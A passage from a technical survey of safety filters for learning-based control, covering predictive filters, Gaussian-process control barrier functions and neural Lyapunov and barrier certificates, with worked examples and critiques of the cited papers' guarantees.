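where $F$ is the factor by which the linearised model with feedback multiplies a deviation, $c$ is the largest noise in standard deviations, and $e(r_i)$ bounds the error from linearising the dynamics and from evaluating the noise only at the planned state. The disagreement $s_e$ does not appear. SafeMPC enlarges its ellipsoids to cover model error, whereas UPSi excludes regions where the model may be wrong and treats the remaining error as zero.

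The proof that these sets contain the true state therefore relies on strong assumptions about the region where $g\ge\xi$:

- The combined mean prediction has negligible bias.
- No network underestimates the noise.
- The noise is bounded, and the engineer knows limits on how quickly the slope of the dynamics and the size of the noise change.

Extending the certainty constraint to the whole tube also requires a limit on the slope of $g$. The first assumption is the hardest to check, because networks that all make the same mistake give similar predictions and therefore a high certainty. To prove that the filter always has a plan, Frauenknecht and colleagues also assume that each new tube is no larger than the corresponding part of the old one, a property that usually has to be proved for tube methods.

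In a test on a simulated cart with a pole, the ellipsoidal reachable sets contained all of 100,000 trajectories. The test used a model trained on 30,000 rollouts and the exact noise bound and slope limits, so it confirms the calculation when its assumptions hold.

### Benchmarks with a simplified filter

For the main experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the filter in ways that remove its guarantee. They left out the linearisation error and the feedback, and checked certainty only along the planned trajectory, not throughout the tube. They used soft constraints and estimated a growing terminal set from states where the filter had found good plans. Because the original backup controller may not work everywhere in this larger set, the filter applied the proposed action unchanged when a stored plan ran out. It therefore lacked the final fallback that the induction relies on.

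They compared UPSi with XMPSC, an ensemble-based filter by Gronauer and colleagues (2024) that has no certainty constraint. Both filtered the actions of a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also trains on simulated data from the ensemble. The tasks were a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and a drone with 12 state variables that had to keep its roll and pitch within 10 degrees. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest results from eight training runs.

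| Task and filter | Steps without a new plan | Actions changed after training | Solving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, UPSi | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Pendulum, XMPSC | 0.56% | 0–50% | 0.25–0.96 s |
| Cart and pole, UPSi | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Cart and pole, XMPSC | 7.15% | 0–80% | 0.41–9.1 s |
| Drone, UPSi | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10–26 s |
| Drone, XMPSC | 0.65% | 0–39% | 4.7–37 s |

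UPSi led to fewer constraint violations during training, most clearly on the cart and the drone, and the controllers performed their tasks about as well as without a filter. It found plans more often even though it intervened more. Frequent interventions need not hurt performance, because many of them may change the action only slightly.

The margins varied between tasks. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the drone's ellipsoid as containing 40% of the predicted distribution, which is the probability that all 12 state variables lie inside it together. The margin for the limit on a single angle is 3.2 standard deviations, so under the model, a state planned right at the tightened limit would exceed the real limit with a probability of less than 0.1%. The pendulum's ellipsoid contains 70% of the distribution, but its margin is only 1.6 standard deviations, which corresponds to a risk of about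 6%.

The comparison favours UPSi somewhat, because Frauenknecht and colleagues chose its settings by grid search, while XMPSC used the values its developers had reported as best. A grid search takes many training runs in which the system may fail, so it would be difficult to repeat on a real drone. Solving time is a more immediate obstacle, since the drone filter needs at least 10 seconds for a single action, although the pendulum filter can run at up to 25 steps a second.

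## Control barrier functions on learned dynamics

A predictive safety filter plans a whole trajectory to check one action. A control barrier function (CBF) moves most of this work to the design stage, when the engineer finds a function $h$ that is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. During operation, the filter only has to limit how fast $h$ falls, a computation that usually takes a few milliseconds or less.

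### The barrier condition

Suppose the state changes at the rate

$$\dot x = f(x) + b(x)\,u + g(x),$$

where $f$ is the known motion without any action, $b$ is the effect of the action and $g$ is the unknown residual. Engineers call such systems control-affine because the action enters linearly. Robot arms and quadrotors have this form. The filter allows an action if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

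for a chosen constant $\alpha > 0$. Deep inside the safe set $h$ may fall quickly, but at the boundary, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all. Under this condition, $e^{\alpha t}h$ never decreases, because its derivative is $e^{\alpha t}(\dot h + \alpha h)$. Therefore $h(t) \ge e^{-\alpha t}h(0)$. If $h$ starts at 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 2, it is still at least 0.027 after one second, and it never becomes negative.

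By the chain rule, $\dot h = \nabla h^\top(f + b\,u + g)$, which is linear in $u$. The filter can therefore find the closest allowed action by solving

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h^\top(f + b\,u + g) \ge -\alpha h .$$

This is a quadratic program with one variable per action dimension. With a single constraint and no action limits, it has a closed-form solution. But $h$ is a valid CBF only if, at every state in the safe set, some available action satisfies the condition.

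### Adding the model's error

With a learned residual, the filter has to satisfy the condition for every value of $g$ in the GP's error band. Take a robot on a line with a wall at 1, so that $h = 1 - x$. Its action is a commanded velocity, and the residual is an unknown drift. At $x = 0.8$, the GP predicts a drift of 0.1 towards the wall. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 2$, the limit on the commanded velocity is

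$$u \le \alpha(1-x) - \mu - \beta\sigma = 0.4 - 0.1 - 2\sigma .$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.05, the robot may command a velocity of up to 0.2 towards the wall. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, the limit is $-0.1$, so the robot has to command a retreat even though it is still 0.2 from the wall. When the drift really is 0.1, this command holds the robot in place. A controller that always commands the highest velocity towards the wall that the filter allows comes to rest $\beta\sigma/\alpha$ from the wall, which is 0.05 for $\sigma = 0.05$ and 0.2 for $\sigma = 0.2$.

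The filter needs only the residual's effect on $\dot h$. In *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021) therefore train a single GP on the difference between the measured rate of change of $h$ and the rate the nominal model predicts. This is much easier than learning a separate residual for every state variable, but a new constraint requires a new GP.

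### When the effect of the action is uncertain

The model may also be wrong about how strongly the action works, for example when a car is heavier than expected. The error in $\dot h$ then grows with the action. In the wall example, let the effect of the action have mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and let the drift have standard deviation $\sigma_g$. If the two are independent, the condition becomes

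$$\alpha(1-x) - \mu - u \;\ge\; \beta\sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_b^2u^2} .$$

The right-hand side is the length of a vector that depends linearly on $u$. Keeping this length below a linear expression is a second-order cone constraint, so the filter now has to solve a second-order cone program. This program is still convex and fast to solve, but it may have no solution even when the actions are unlimited. The table shows the allowed actions for $\sigma_g = 0.2$, with the other values as before.

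| Uncertainty $\sigma_b$ | At $x = 0.8$ | At $x = 0.9$ | At the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $-0.10$ or less | $-0.35$ or less | $-0.67$ or less |
| 0.49 | $-0.12$ or less | $-0.66$ or less | $-5.7$ or less |
| 0.6 | between $-1.23$ and $-0.13$ | none | none |

With $\sigma_b = 0.6$, commanding a faster retreat eventually makes matters worse, because the possible error grows faster than the predicted benefit.

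Castañeda and colleagues work out exactly when a solution exists. It is sufficient that, along some direction of the action, the predicted effect on $h$ exceeds $\beta$ times its standard deviation. In the example, this means $\beta\sigma_b < 1$, or $\sigma_b < 0.5$. The second row of the table satisfies this only narrowly, and the required action at the wall is correspondingly large. When the sufficient condition fails, a solution may still exist, but only if

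$$\Big(\frac{v}{\sigma_g}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_b}\Big)^2 \ge \beta^2 ,$$

where $v = \alpha(1-x)-\mu$ is the predicted slack without any action. For $\sigma_b = 0.6$, the left-hand side is 5.0 at $x = 0.8$ and 3.0 at $x = 0.9$, compared with the required 4. The full theorem adds a condition on the sign of the slack, which makes the test exact. A controller can run this test before it solves the program.

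The filter therefore needs data with varied actions near the states where it will intervene, because recordings with no action reduce $\sigma_g$ but provide no information about $\sigma_b$. One well-understood direction is enough, though, so a robot with many motors does not have to try every combination of commands. Castañeda and colleagues expect this to be less demanding than the usual requirement that data excite the whole system, but they leave precise conditions on the data to future work.

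The researchers tested the filter on a simulated car following another that drives at 14 m/s. The car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind, so $h = z - 1.8v$, where $z$ is the gap and $v$ is the following car's speed. Its true mass was 3,300 kg, twice the value in the nominal model, so braking was half as effective as predicted. A filter using the nominal model violated the constraint after about seven seconds. The researchers trained a GP on that run, ran the simulation again until the program had no solution, added the new data and repeated the process. The program always became unsolvable before the car became unsafe. After seven episodes and 189 data points, the car completed the run safely and behaved almost as it did under a filter that knew the true dynamics.

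This procedure relies on stopping the simulation whenever no action qualifies, but a real car would still be moving and would need a backup controller. The first batch of data also came from a run that broke the constraint.

### Probabilities for a moment and for a whole run

If the GP's error band holds at all states and actions at once, the probability that it holds applies to a run of any length. Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, use this to derive a lower bound on the probability that the system never enters the unsafe region. For $n$ state variables whose bands each hold with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the bound is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

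They also search for the barrier function instead of assuming one. The engineer chooses its form, such as a quadratic polynomial, and a finite list of actions. A solver proposes coefficients, then looks for a state at which no listed action meets the barrier condition for every error in the band. If it finds one, it adds that state to its requirements and proposes new coefficients. The condition is stricter than usual because it sets $\alpha = 0$, which means $h$ must not decrease anywhere in the operating region. The search may never terminate.

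For a simulated jet engine with two state variables and nine possible actions, the method found a barrier function from 35 samples and gave a safety probability of at least 98.39%. However, Jagtap and colleagues could not compute the theoretical $\beta$, so they set the error band to 0.05 and used a million Monte Carlo samples to estimate the probability that the error stays within it. This band is only 1.4 times the GP's largest standard deviation, so under the GP's own distribution, the error at the least certain state alone would exceed it with a probability of about 16%. The 98.39% therefore does not follow from the GP's stated uncertainty and must refer to some other source of randomness.

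A Bayesian filter has a weaker guarantee. In *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) treat the unknown dynamics as a random draw from a GP, so the slack in the barrier condition is normally distributed for any given state and action. To meet the condition with 99% probability, the mean slack must be at least 2.33 times its standard deviation. The 99% applies to each moment separately, not to the whole run. If no action qualifies, they suggest handing control to a person or collecting more data.

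### Constraints that the action affects only indirectly

A car's brakes change its speed, and only the speed changes its distance $p$ from a wall. With $h = p$, the rate $\dot h = -v$ does not contain the action, so the filter cannot enforce the barrier condition directly. The usual remedy is to apply the condition twice. The quantity $\zeta = \dot h + k_1h$ has to stay non-negative, which keeps $h$ non-negative, and the filter enforces $\dot\zeta \ge -k_2\zeta$. For a braking deceleration $u$, this gives

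$$u \ge (k_1+k_2)\,v - k_1k_2\,p .$$

With $k_1 = k_2 = 2$, a car travelling at 1 m/s starts braking 1 m from the wall. If it is still travelling at 1 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, it has to brake at 2 m/s². The car must also start with $\zeta \ge 0$, which means its initial speed can be at most $k_1p$.

Model error now enters through every derivative up to the one that contains the action. For two derivatives, the total error in the condition is the error in $\ddot h$ plus $(k_1+k_2)$ times the error in $\dot h$. In *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes*, Aali and Liu (2024) prove that the error separates from the nominal prediction in this way only if the condition uses constant gains such as $k_1$ and $k_2$, not nonlinear functions of $h$ and $\zeta$. One GP can then learn the total error, and the filter again solves a second-order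 cone program. They assume that the action first appears in the same derivative of $h$ for the true system and the model.

They train this GP on derivatives of $h$ estimated from differences between successive measurements, and this differencing amplifies noise. If a robot measures only its position, every 10 ms with independent errors of 1 mm, the estimated acceleration has a standard deviation of about 24 m/s². Measuring speed or acceleration directly avoids much of this problem.

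The Bayesian filter also requires a larger margin with two or more derivatives. The slack then contains products of uncertain quantities and is no longer normally distributed, so Dhiman and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with the given mean and variance. For a probability of 99%, the margin rises from 2.33 to 9.95 standard deviations.

### Learning while the filter is running

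Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, place a barrier filter behind a reinforcement-learning controller and update the GP after every episode. Their condition compares successive time steps:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_k) - \epsilon .$$

The slack $\epsilon$ keeps the problem solvable when the actuators are too weak, and the filter uses it only as a last resort. If the shortfall never exceeds $\epsilon$, $h$ stays above $-\epsilon/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a shortfall of 0.01 per step can add up to a violation of 0.1.

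A second network learns the filter's past corrections and adds them to the controller's proposals, so the learning algorithm improves on the safe actions the system executed rather than the unsafe ones it proposed. In one simulation, a pendulum had to stay within one radian of upright, while the nominal model overestimated its mass and length by 40%. The filtered pendulum stayed within this limit throughout training, while the same learning algorithms without the filter violated it severely. In a simulated line of five cars, the filtered car always kept its minimum distance of 2 m, while almost all trials without the filter had collisions.

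In the theorem, the safety guarantee for the whole run has the same probability as the GP's error band. This requires the band to hold at every visited state at once, but Cheng and colleagues' 95% confidence multiplier of 2 on the standard deviation covers only one state at a time. The simulations are better evidence that the filter works in practice than that the stated probability is correct.

Updating a GP during an episode is harder because the computation grows with the data. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2025) keeps the number of data points fixed at 100. Half of them describe the area around the current state, and half retain information about other regions. Each new measurement replaces the local point with the least influence on the current prediction. That point moves to the other half, and the algorithm then deletes the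 point in that half that is most similar to the rest of the data. Updating the previous matrix inverse instead of computing a new one reduces the computation from cubic to quadratic in the number of points. The filter gradually blends each new model with the last to avoid sudden jumps in the constraint.

In simulations of a pendulum and a wheeled robot with 1,000 updates a second, all versions of the filter satisfied the constraints. When the error bound stayed at its initial value, however, the filter stopped the pendulum from following its target near the limits and permanently interfered with the robot. Updating the bound removed most of this interference. The guarantee requires a known norm bound, which Gutierrez and Hoagg set to 100, and exact knowledge of the action's effect.

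In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace both the GP and the norm bound. They fit a model that is linear in the action and built from random sine and cosine functions of the state. They then measure how far the predicted slack in the barrier condition is from the true slack, and use adaptive conformal prediction to turn these errors into a margin. Because the margin is the same for every action, the filter avoids the second-order cone constraint. It took about 0.4 ms per step, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 ms for a similar model that was not linear in the action.

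Training was repeated 100 times on each of two simulated systems, and a run counted as safe if $h$ stayed positive in every episode.

| System | No filter | Filter without margin | Filter with conformal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The "no filter" column shows results for LC³, an earlier learning method. The violations without the margin were small. On the cart, the lowest value of $h$ averaged $-0.013$, which corresponds to a cart at rest 1.6 cm beyond its 2.5 m limit, so a small margin was enough to turn most failures into successes.

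Zhou and colleagues' theorem uses the 2% target failure rate as a probability at every step, but adaptive conformal prediction controls only the long-run share of errors outside the margin. Even if the risk were 2% at each step and the steps were independent, only 13% of 100-step runs would have no errors outside the margin, so the per-step rate can't explain why most runs were safe. They were safe because a small violation of the barrier condition only lets $h$ fall too fast, and the filter can correct this at the next step if the state is not already at the boundary.

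### Actuator limits and the time between updates

Most of these guarantees assume that $h$ is valid for the true system, which can be false if the actuators are weak. In the braking example, a car on the edge of the allowed region, where $v = k_1p$, needs a deceleration of $k_1v$. Brakes that deliver at most 2 m/s² can provide this up to 1 m/s if $k_1$ is 2, but only up to 0.5 m/s if $k_1$ is 4. A smaller gain keeps the condition achievable at higher speeds but makes the car stay further from the wall.

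Castañeda and colleagues assume that a barrier function designed for the nominal model also works for the true system, and they put no limit on the action. In their example, a car at 24 m/s with exactly the minimum gap has to decelerate at 5.6 m/s². If the road is too slippery for this, the gap falls below the minimum even when the GP's error bound is correct. Gutierrez and Hoagg's filter has no action limits either. The initial error bound for their pendulum corresponds to a torque of about 11 N·m, more than 30 times the cap on the main controller's command.

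If $h$ is not valid under the actuator limits, adding those limits to the optimisation can leave the filter without a solution or, with a slack variable, let the state leave the safe set. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a valid safe set and that computing one is difficult. Jagtap and colleagues' search checks the available actions, but it has to verify the whole operating region, which becomes harder with every additional state variable. Other researchers compute $h$ as a safety value function or train a neural network to represent it.

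The proof that $h$ stays non-negative also requires the condition to be satisfied at all times, but a digital controller keeps each action fixed until the next update. In the wall example with a constant error band, the robot covers at most $\alpha(1-x)$ per second, so it cannot reach the wall before the next update if updates are at most $1/\alpha$ seconds apart. This limit is 0.5 s for $\alpha = 2$ and 5 ms for $\alpha = 200$.

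If the dynamics vary with the state, the filter needs additional slack. Dhiman and colleagues require the barrier condition to hold with a margin $\zeta_0$ and calculate how long the action then remains safe:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L}\ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{L\,\zeta_0}{(L+\alpha)\,L_h\,\|\dot x\|}\Big).$$

Here $L$ and $L_h$ are upper bounds on the slopes of the dynamics and of $h$. In the wall example with $\sigma = 0.05$, a margin of 0.1 halves the velocity limit from 0.2 to 0.1. For $L = 1$, the robot can then hold its action for about 0.1 seconds. But $L$ has to be derived from the GP. In a simulation of a car-like vehicle, Dhiman and colleagues' theoretical value was a few orders of magnitude larger than a numerical estimate. If $L$ were 1,000 instead of 1, the filter would have to update every 0.3 ms.

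## Neural barrier and Lyapunov certificates learned with the dynamics

An engineer can often write down a barrier function for a wall or a following distance, but rarely for a robot with many state variables and weak motors. A neural network can represent the much more complicated functions such a robot needs. To be useful for safety, the network has to be a certificate, which is a function that proves the system is safe or stable if it meets certain conditions at every state in a region. Training enforces these conditions only at sampled states, so a separate verification step has to cover the rest of the region.

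### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

A barrier function shows that the system stays inside a set. A Lyapunov function $V$ also shows that it approaches a target, such as a pendulum's upright position. Let the target be at $x=0$, and let $F(x)$ be the rate at which the state changes under a given controller. The conditions are

$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \;\text{ and }\; \nabla V(x)^\top F(x)<0 \;\text{ for } x\neq 0 .$$

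$V$ therefore falls along every trajectory until the system reaches the target. For example, if $\dot x=-x+x^3$ and $V=x^2$, then $\dot V=-2x^2(1-x^2)$, which is negative when $0<|x|<1$.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. In the example it is the interval between $-1$ and 1. For most systems nobody can calculate it exactly, but a Lyapunov function gives an inner estimate. If the conditions hold throughout some region, any set $\{V\le c\}$ that fits inside that region is part of the region of attraction, because the state would have to reach a higher value of $V$ to leave the set. A state that starts elsewhere in the region may leave it while $V$ is still falling, so the conditions do not guarantee convergence from the whole region.

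### The learner and the verifier

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) trains a controller and a Lyapunov network together and uses a constraint solver to check the result. Later methods follow the same loop:

1. The learner adjusts the networks to reduce a loss that adds up the violations of the certificate conditions at sampled states.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
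3. If it finds one, the learner adds this state to the training data, often with some of its neighbours, and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid.

The loop may never end, because each correction can create a new violation elsewhere. It works best on a controller that already nearly succeeds. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested the loop on its own in simulation, on a cart with a pole and on a planar quadrotor, and it never produced a working controller. They then added an earlier training stage that samples states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. Random sampling did not work, since the region they found for the cart filled less than 1% of the training domain. After the first stage, all simulated trajectories converged,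 but verification still failed. With both stages, all five training runs on the cart ended in a formal proof.

### How verifiers cover every state

One kind of verifier is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which treats the conditions as a logical formula and searches for a state that violates them. The solver dReal handles functions such as sine and tanh. It either proves that no violation exists or returns a small box of states that may contain one. A reported violation can be a false alarm caused by the solver's numerical tolerance, but a proof is reliable.

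Bound propagation instead calculates upper and lower limits on a formula over a whole region. Suppose the verifier has to show that $x^2-x$ stays below 0.3 for $x$ between 0 and 1. Bounding each term separately gives $x^2\le 1$ and $-x\le 0$, so the upper limit on the sum is 1, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier therefore splits the interval in half. The limit on the left half is 0.25, which is low enough. The limit on the right half is 0.5, so the verifier splits that half again and obtains limits of 0.06 and 0.25. Repeatedly splitting undecided regions in this way is called branch and bound.

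In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) bound the terms of the barrier condition with linear functions of the state instead of constants. Linear bounds are tighter because they capture how the terms vary together. The condition contains the gradient of the barrier function $h$, so the paper extends the technique from a network's output to its gradient. The same technique can bound the dynamics model if it is also a neural network.

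For a barrier network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, their verifier took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635 seconds. For a network with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, their verifier took 145 seconds and dReal timed out. But verifying another network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes and about three million regions, so the time depends heavily on the system as well as on the network's size.

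The number of state variables is the main obstacle. Halving a region along every axis produces four pieces with two state variables, 64 with six and 4,096 with twelve. Li and colleagues' verification times show the effect:

| System | State variables | dReal | Bound propagation with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
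| Cart and pole | 4 | no result | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | not reported | 209,504 s |

The quadrotor proof took more than two days and shows only that the state never leaves a certain set, not that it converges. Li and colleagues could not prove stability for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, although all of the more than one million trajectories they simulated converged.

### From the learned model to the real system

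These verifiers need a formula for the dynamics. If that formula is a learned model, the proof applies to the model and not necessarily to the real system. Suppose the learned model is $\dot x=-x+x^3$ and the real system is $\dot x=-x+x^3+0.1$. The certificate correctly proves that the model converges to the target from $x=0.97$, but the real system moves away from the target from that state and never returns.

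The proof carries over if the condition holds with enough slack. Let $\hat F$ be the learned closed-loop dynamics and let $\varepsilon$ limit the model error, so that $\|F-\hat F\|\le\varepsilon$. If $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, its gradient is never longer than $L$. Then

$$\nabla V^\top F=\nabla V^\top\hat F+\nabla V^\top(F-\hat F)\;\le\;\nabla V^\top\hat F+L\varepsilon .$$

$V$ therefore falls on the real system wherever the model satisfies $\nabla V^\top\hat F<-L\varepsilon$. For a barrier function, the same argument adds $L\varepsilon$ to the required rate of change:

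$$\nabla h^\top\hat F\ge-\alpha h+L\varepsilon .$$

In the example, $V=x^2$ has a slope of at most 2 between $-1$ and 1, so an error of 0.1 requires a slack of 0.2. The condition becomes $2x^2(1-x^2)>0.2$, which holds at distances between 0.34 and 0.94 from the target. The certificate now covers starting states up to 0.94 from the target and guarantees only that the system comes within 0.34 of it. Using the actual slope $2|x|$ at each state, instead of its largest value, widens the range to 0.10 to 0.95. No method could do better with the same error bound, because the real system comes to rest at $x=0.10$ and moves away from the target beyond $x=0.95$.

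The condition with slack always fails close to the target, where the gradient of $V$ shrinks to zero, so a method has to exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and treat it separately. Li and colleagues prove that the state enters a small set around the target and stays there. They also point out that *Neural Lyapunov Control* does not ensure that the controller can hold the system at the target, which invalidates the paper's claim of convergence.

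### Neural Lyapunov control with unknown dynamics

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, combine the loop with this margin. They train a network $\phi$ to predict the state's rate of change from the state and action. They then keep $\phi$ fixed while training the controller and the Lyapunov function, and use dReal to check the condition with slack.

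To bound the model error, they compare each state and action with the nearest sample:

$$\varepsilon\le K_f\,d+e_{\max}+K_\phi\,d .$$

Here $e_{\max}$ is the largest prediction error at any sample, and $d$ is the largest distance from any state and action to the nearest sample. The real dynamics and the network have Lipschitz constants $K_f$ and $K_\phi$. Between any state and action and the nearest sample, the real dynamics can change by at most $K_f d$ and the prediction by at most $K_\phi d$.

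One of their examples is a simulated wheeled vehicle that follows a circular path. Its values are $K_f=45$, $K_\phi=108$, $d=0.0001$ and $e_{\max}=0.007$, which give

$$\varepsilon\le(45+108)\times0.0001+0.007=0.0223 .$$

The Lyapunov function has a slope of at most 4.43, so the required slack is $4.43\times0.0223\approx0.099$. The verifier confirmed a slack of 0.1. The training loss also penalises steep Lyapunov functions to keep the required slack small. Multiplying $V$ by a small constant would not help, because it would reduce the required slack and the rate at which $V$ falls by the same factor.

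In all three of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the certified region was larger than the one from a standard linear design. The certificates also remained valid when the researchers checked them with the true equations.

However, the error bound is hard to establish outside a simulation. The vehicle has two state variables and one action between $-5$ and 5. Placing a sample within 0.0001 of every combination of state and action would take at least 4.8 trillion samples. Zhou and colleagues used nine million to train the model of a system with two state variables and no action. Sampling only the actions that the controller would choose is enough for the proof and would take far fewer samples, but the engineer would have to sample again whenever the controller changed. The bound also requires measurements without noise and a known $K_f$, which Zhou and colleagues calculated for the vehicle from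 its true equations. They also assume that, near the target, the linearised dynamics are known and a linear controller works.

### Training the model and the certificate together

Training the model before the certificate keeps the certificate from influencing the model, but it can produce a model that is hard to certify. In Zhou and colleagues' pendulum example, the network's Lipschitz constant was 634, while that of the real dynamics was at most 33. The network's constant accounted for more than 80% of the error bound. If it had matched that of the real dynamics, the bound would have been less than a quarter as large, assuming the same errors at the samples.

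Training the model, controller and certificate together could encourage a smoother model. It could also reduce the model's errors along the gradient of the certificate $V$, which are the only errors that affect how fast $V$ falls.

The danger is that the learner can also reduce the certificate loss by making the model wrong. Suppose that under the current controller, deviations from the target really grow by a factor of 1.2 per step. The model predicts a factor $m$, and the certificate $V=|x|$ requires a factor of at most 0.9. A joint loss might be

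$$(m-1.2)^2+\lambda\max(0,\,m-0.9) .$$

The best value is $m=1.1$ for $\lambda=0.2$ and $m=0.9$ for any $\lambda \geq 0.6$. With $m=0.9$, the model satisfies the certificate although the real system is unstable. If the controller is trained too, the learner can improve the controller instead of changing the model, but nothing in the loss favours this.

The margin reveals the mistake if the engineer measures the model error on data that the learner did not use. The model is wrong by $0.3|x|$ and $V$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the next value of $V$ could be as high as $0.9|x|+0.3|x|=1.2|x|$. This is larger than the current value, so the certificate fails. The engineer can also prevent the problem during training by updating the model using only the prediction loss.

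Some methods go further and build stability into the model. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes models that are linear in learned coordinates, with all eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude, so that every deviation dies out. If deviations in the real system grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, such a model cannot learn this from any data. A restriction from physics is less risky when the real system obeys it. For example, port-Hamiltonian networks cannot gain more energy than their inputs supply. Drgoňa and colleagues note that this energy limit alone does not make a chosen target stable.

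### Surrogates that are stable by design

Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, adapt an idea that Kolter and Manek introduced in 2019 for learning stable dynamics models. They train a controller and a Lyapunov function together for a system with known dynamics. Let $q$ be the unit vector along the gradient of $V$, so that $q^\top F$ is the speed at which the state moves towards higher values of $V$. The surrogate removes just enough of this motion to make the state move towards lower values at a speed of at least $\omega$:

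$$\hat F=F-q\,\max(0,\;q^\top F+\omega) .$$

The surrogate is therefore always stable, even if the real closed loop is not. Training reduces the difference $e=\|F-\hat F\|$ between the two, and the theorem guarantees that the real closed loop is stable if $e<\omega$ everywhere outside a neighbourhood of the target where the linear part of the controller stabilizes it.

Substituting the definition of $\hat F$ shows that $e<\omega$ is equivalent to $q^\top F<0$, the ordinary Lyapunov condition for the real closed loop. The surrogate gives the learner a useful training target but does not make verification easier. With a learned model, $e$ would have to stay below $\omega-\varepsilon$ to allow for model error.

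Pauli and Barreau did not formally verify this condition, but in a check on a grid, violations appeared only near the target. In one simulated system, the learned controller converged from all 12 starting states inside the training region in each of five training runs, while a linear controller converged from four of the 12. On a Van der Pol oscillator, one version settled in 6.0 seconds but needed a peak action of 8,614. A version that required a slower decrease far from the target settled in 12.6 seconds with a peak action of 28.7. The method does not yet account for action limits.

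### Barrier certificates from a few samples

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, avoid the margin by assuming that the data determine the dynamics exactly. The engineer supplies a list of functions, such as $x_1$, $\sin^2 x_1$ and $e^{-x_1}$, that includes every term in the true equations, so only the coefficients are unknown. If the measurements have no noise and are varied enough, solving a set of linear equations gives the exact coefficients. The three examples used single trajectories of five to seven samples.

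Their certificate $B$ is low in safe states and high in unsafe ones, the reverse of $h$. An ordinary certificate of this kind must not increase at any step. A $k$-inductive certificate can rise by up to a chosen amount $r$ per step, as long as it is no higher after $k$ steps than it was at the start. With $k=2$ and $r=0.1$, if $B$ starts at or below 0, it can reach at most 0.1 after one step and must be back at or below 0 after two. The system is safe if $B$ is above 0.1 in every unsafe state.

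This relaxed condition lets simpler functions serve as certificates. In a strongly nonlinear example, a network with four hidden neurons passed verification after the learner retrained it once with 20 points near a violation. A polynomial example took seven rounds. In all three examples, the certificate failed the ordinary condition, although a different function might have satisfied it.

All three systems had two state variables, and Wooding and colleagues knew their lists contained every true term. With so few samples, almost no data is left to test whether a list is complete. If a list omits friction, for example, the fitted coefficients can still reproduce the recorded trajectory almost perfectly, and the verifier will then prove safety for the wrong equations. A certificate for such a model needs the margin $L\varepsilon$ again.

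### Checking a certificate at run time

A running system visits only a tiny part of its state space, so a monitor can check the certificate just ahead of the current state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, compare the number of grid points needed to check the whole state space with the number needed along one trajectory. If 100 points are enough along each axis, a system with six state variables requires $100^6$, or a trillion, points, while a single trajectory might need only about 100. The reduction is smaller in practice because the future trajectory is unknown. The monitor instead uses the limits on the actions to compute a region containing every state the system could reach within a given time, and checks the certificate there. If the check fails, a fail-safe controller takes over.

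The test simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. Verification over the whole state space did not finish within two hours for a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

The monitor finds more violations when it predicts further ahead. For a 16-layer network that a full verification had already shown to be invalid, it raised a warning in five of 323 runs with a four-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. Some of these warnings may have been unnecessary, because the predicted region also contains states that the satellite would never have visited.

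The monitor still relies on a model of the system. If the model is learned, the predicted region has to account for the model error, and the certificate condition needs slack to cover it. But the error bound only has to hold near the current trajectory, where it may be much smaller than the worst error over the state space. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a warning can come too late if the system is already close to the edge of its safe set.

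## Enlarging the safe set during exploration

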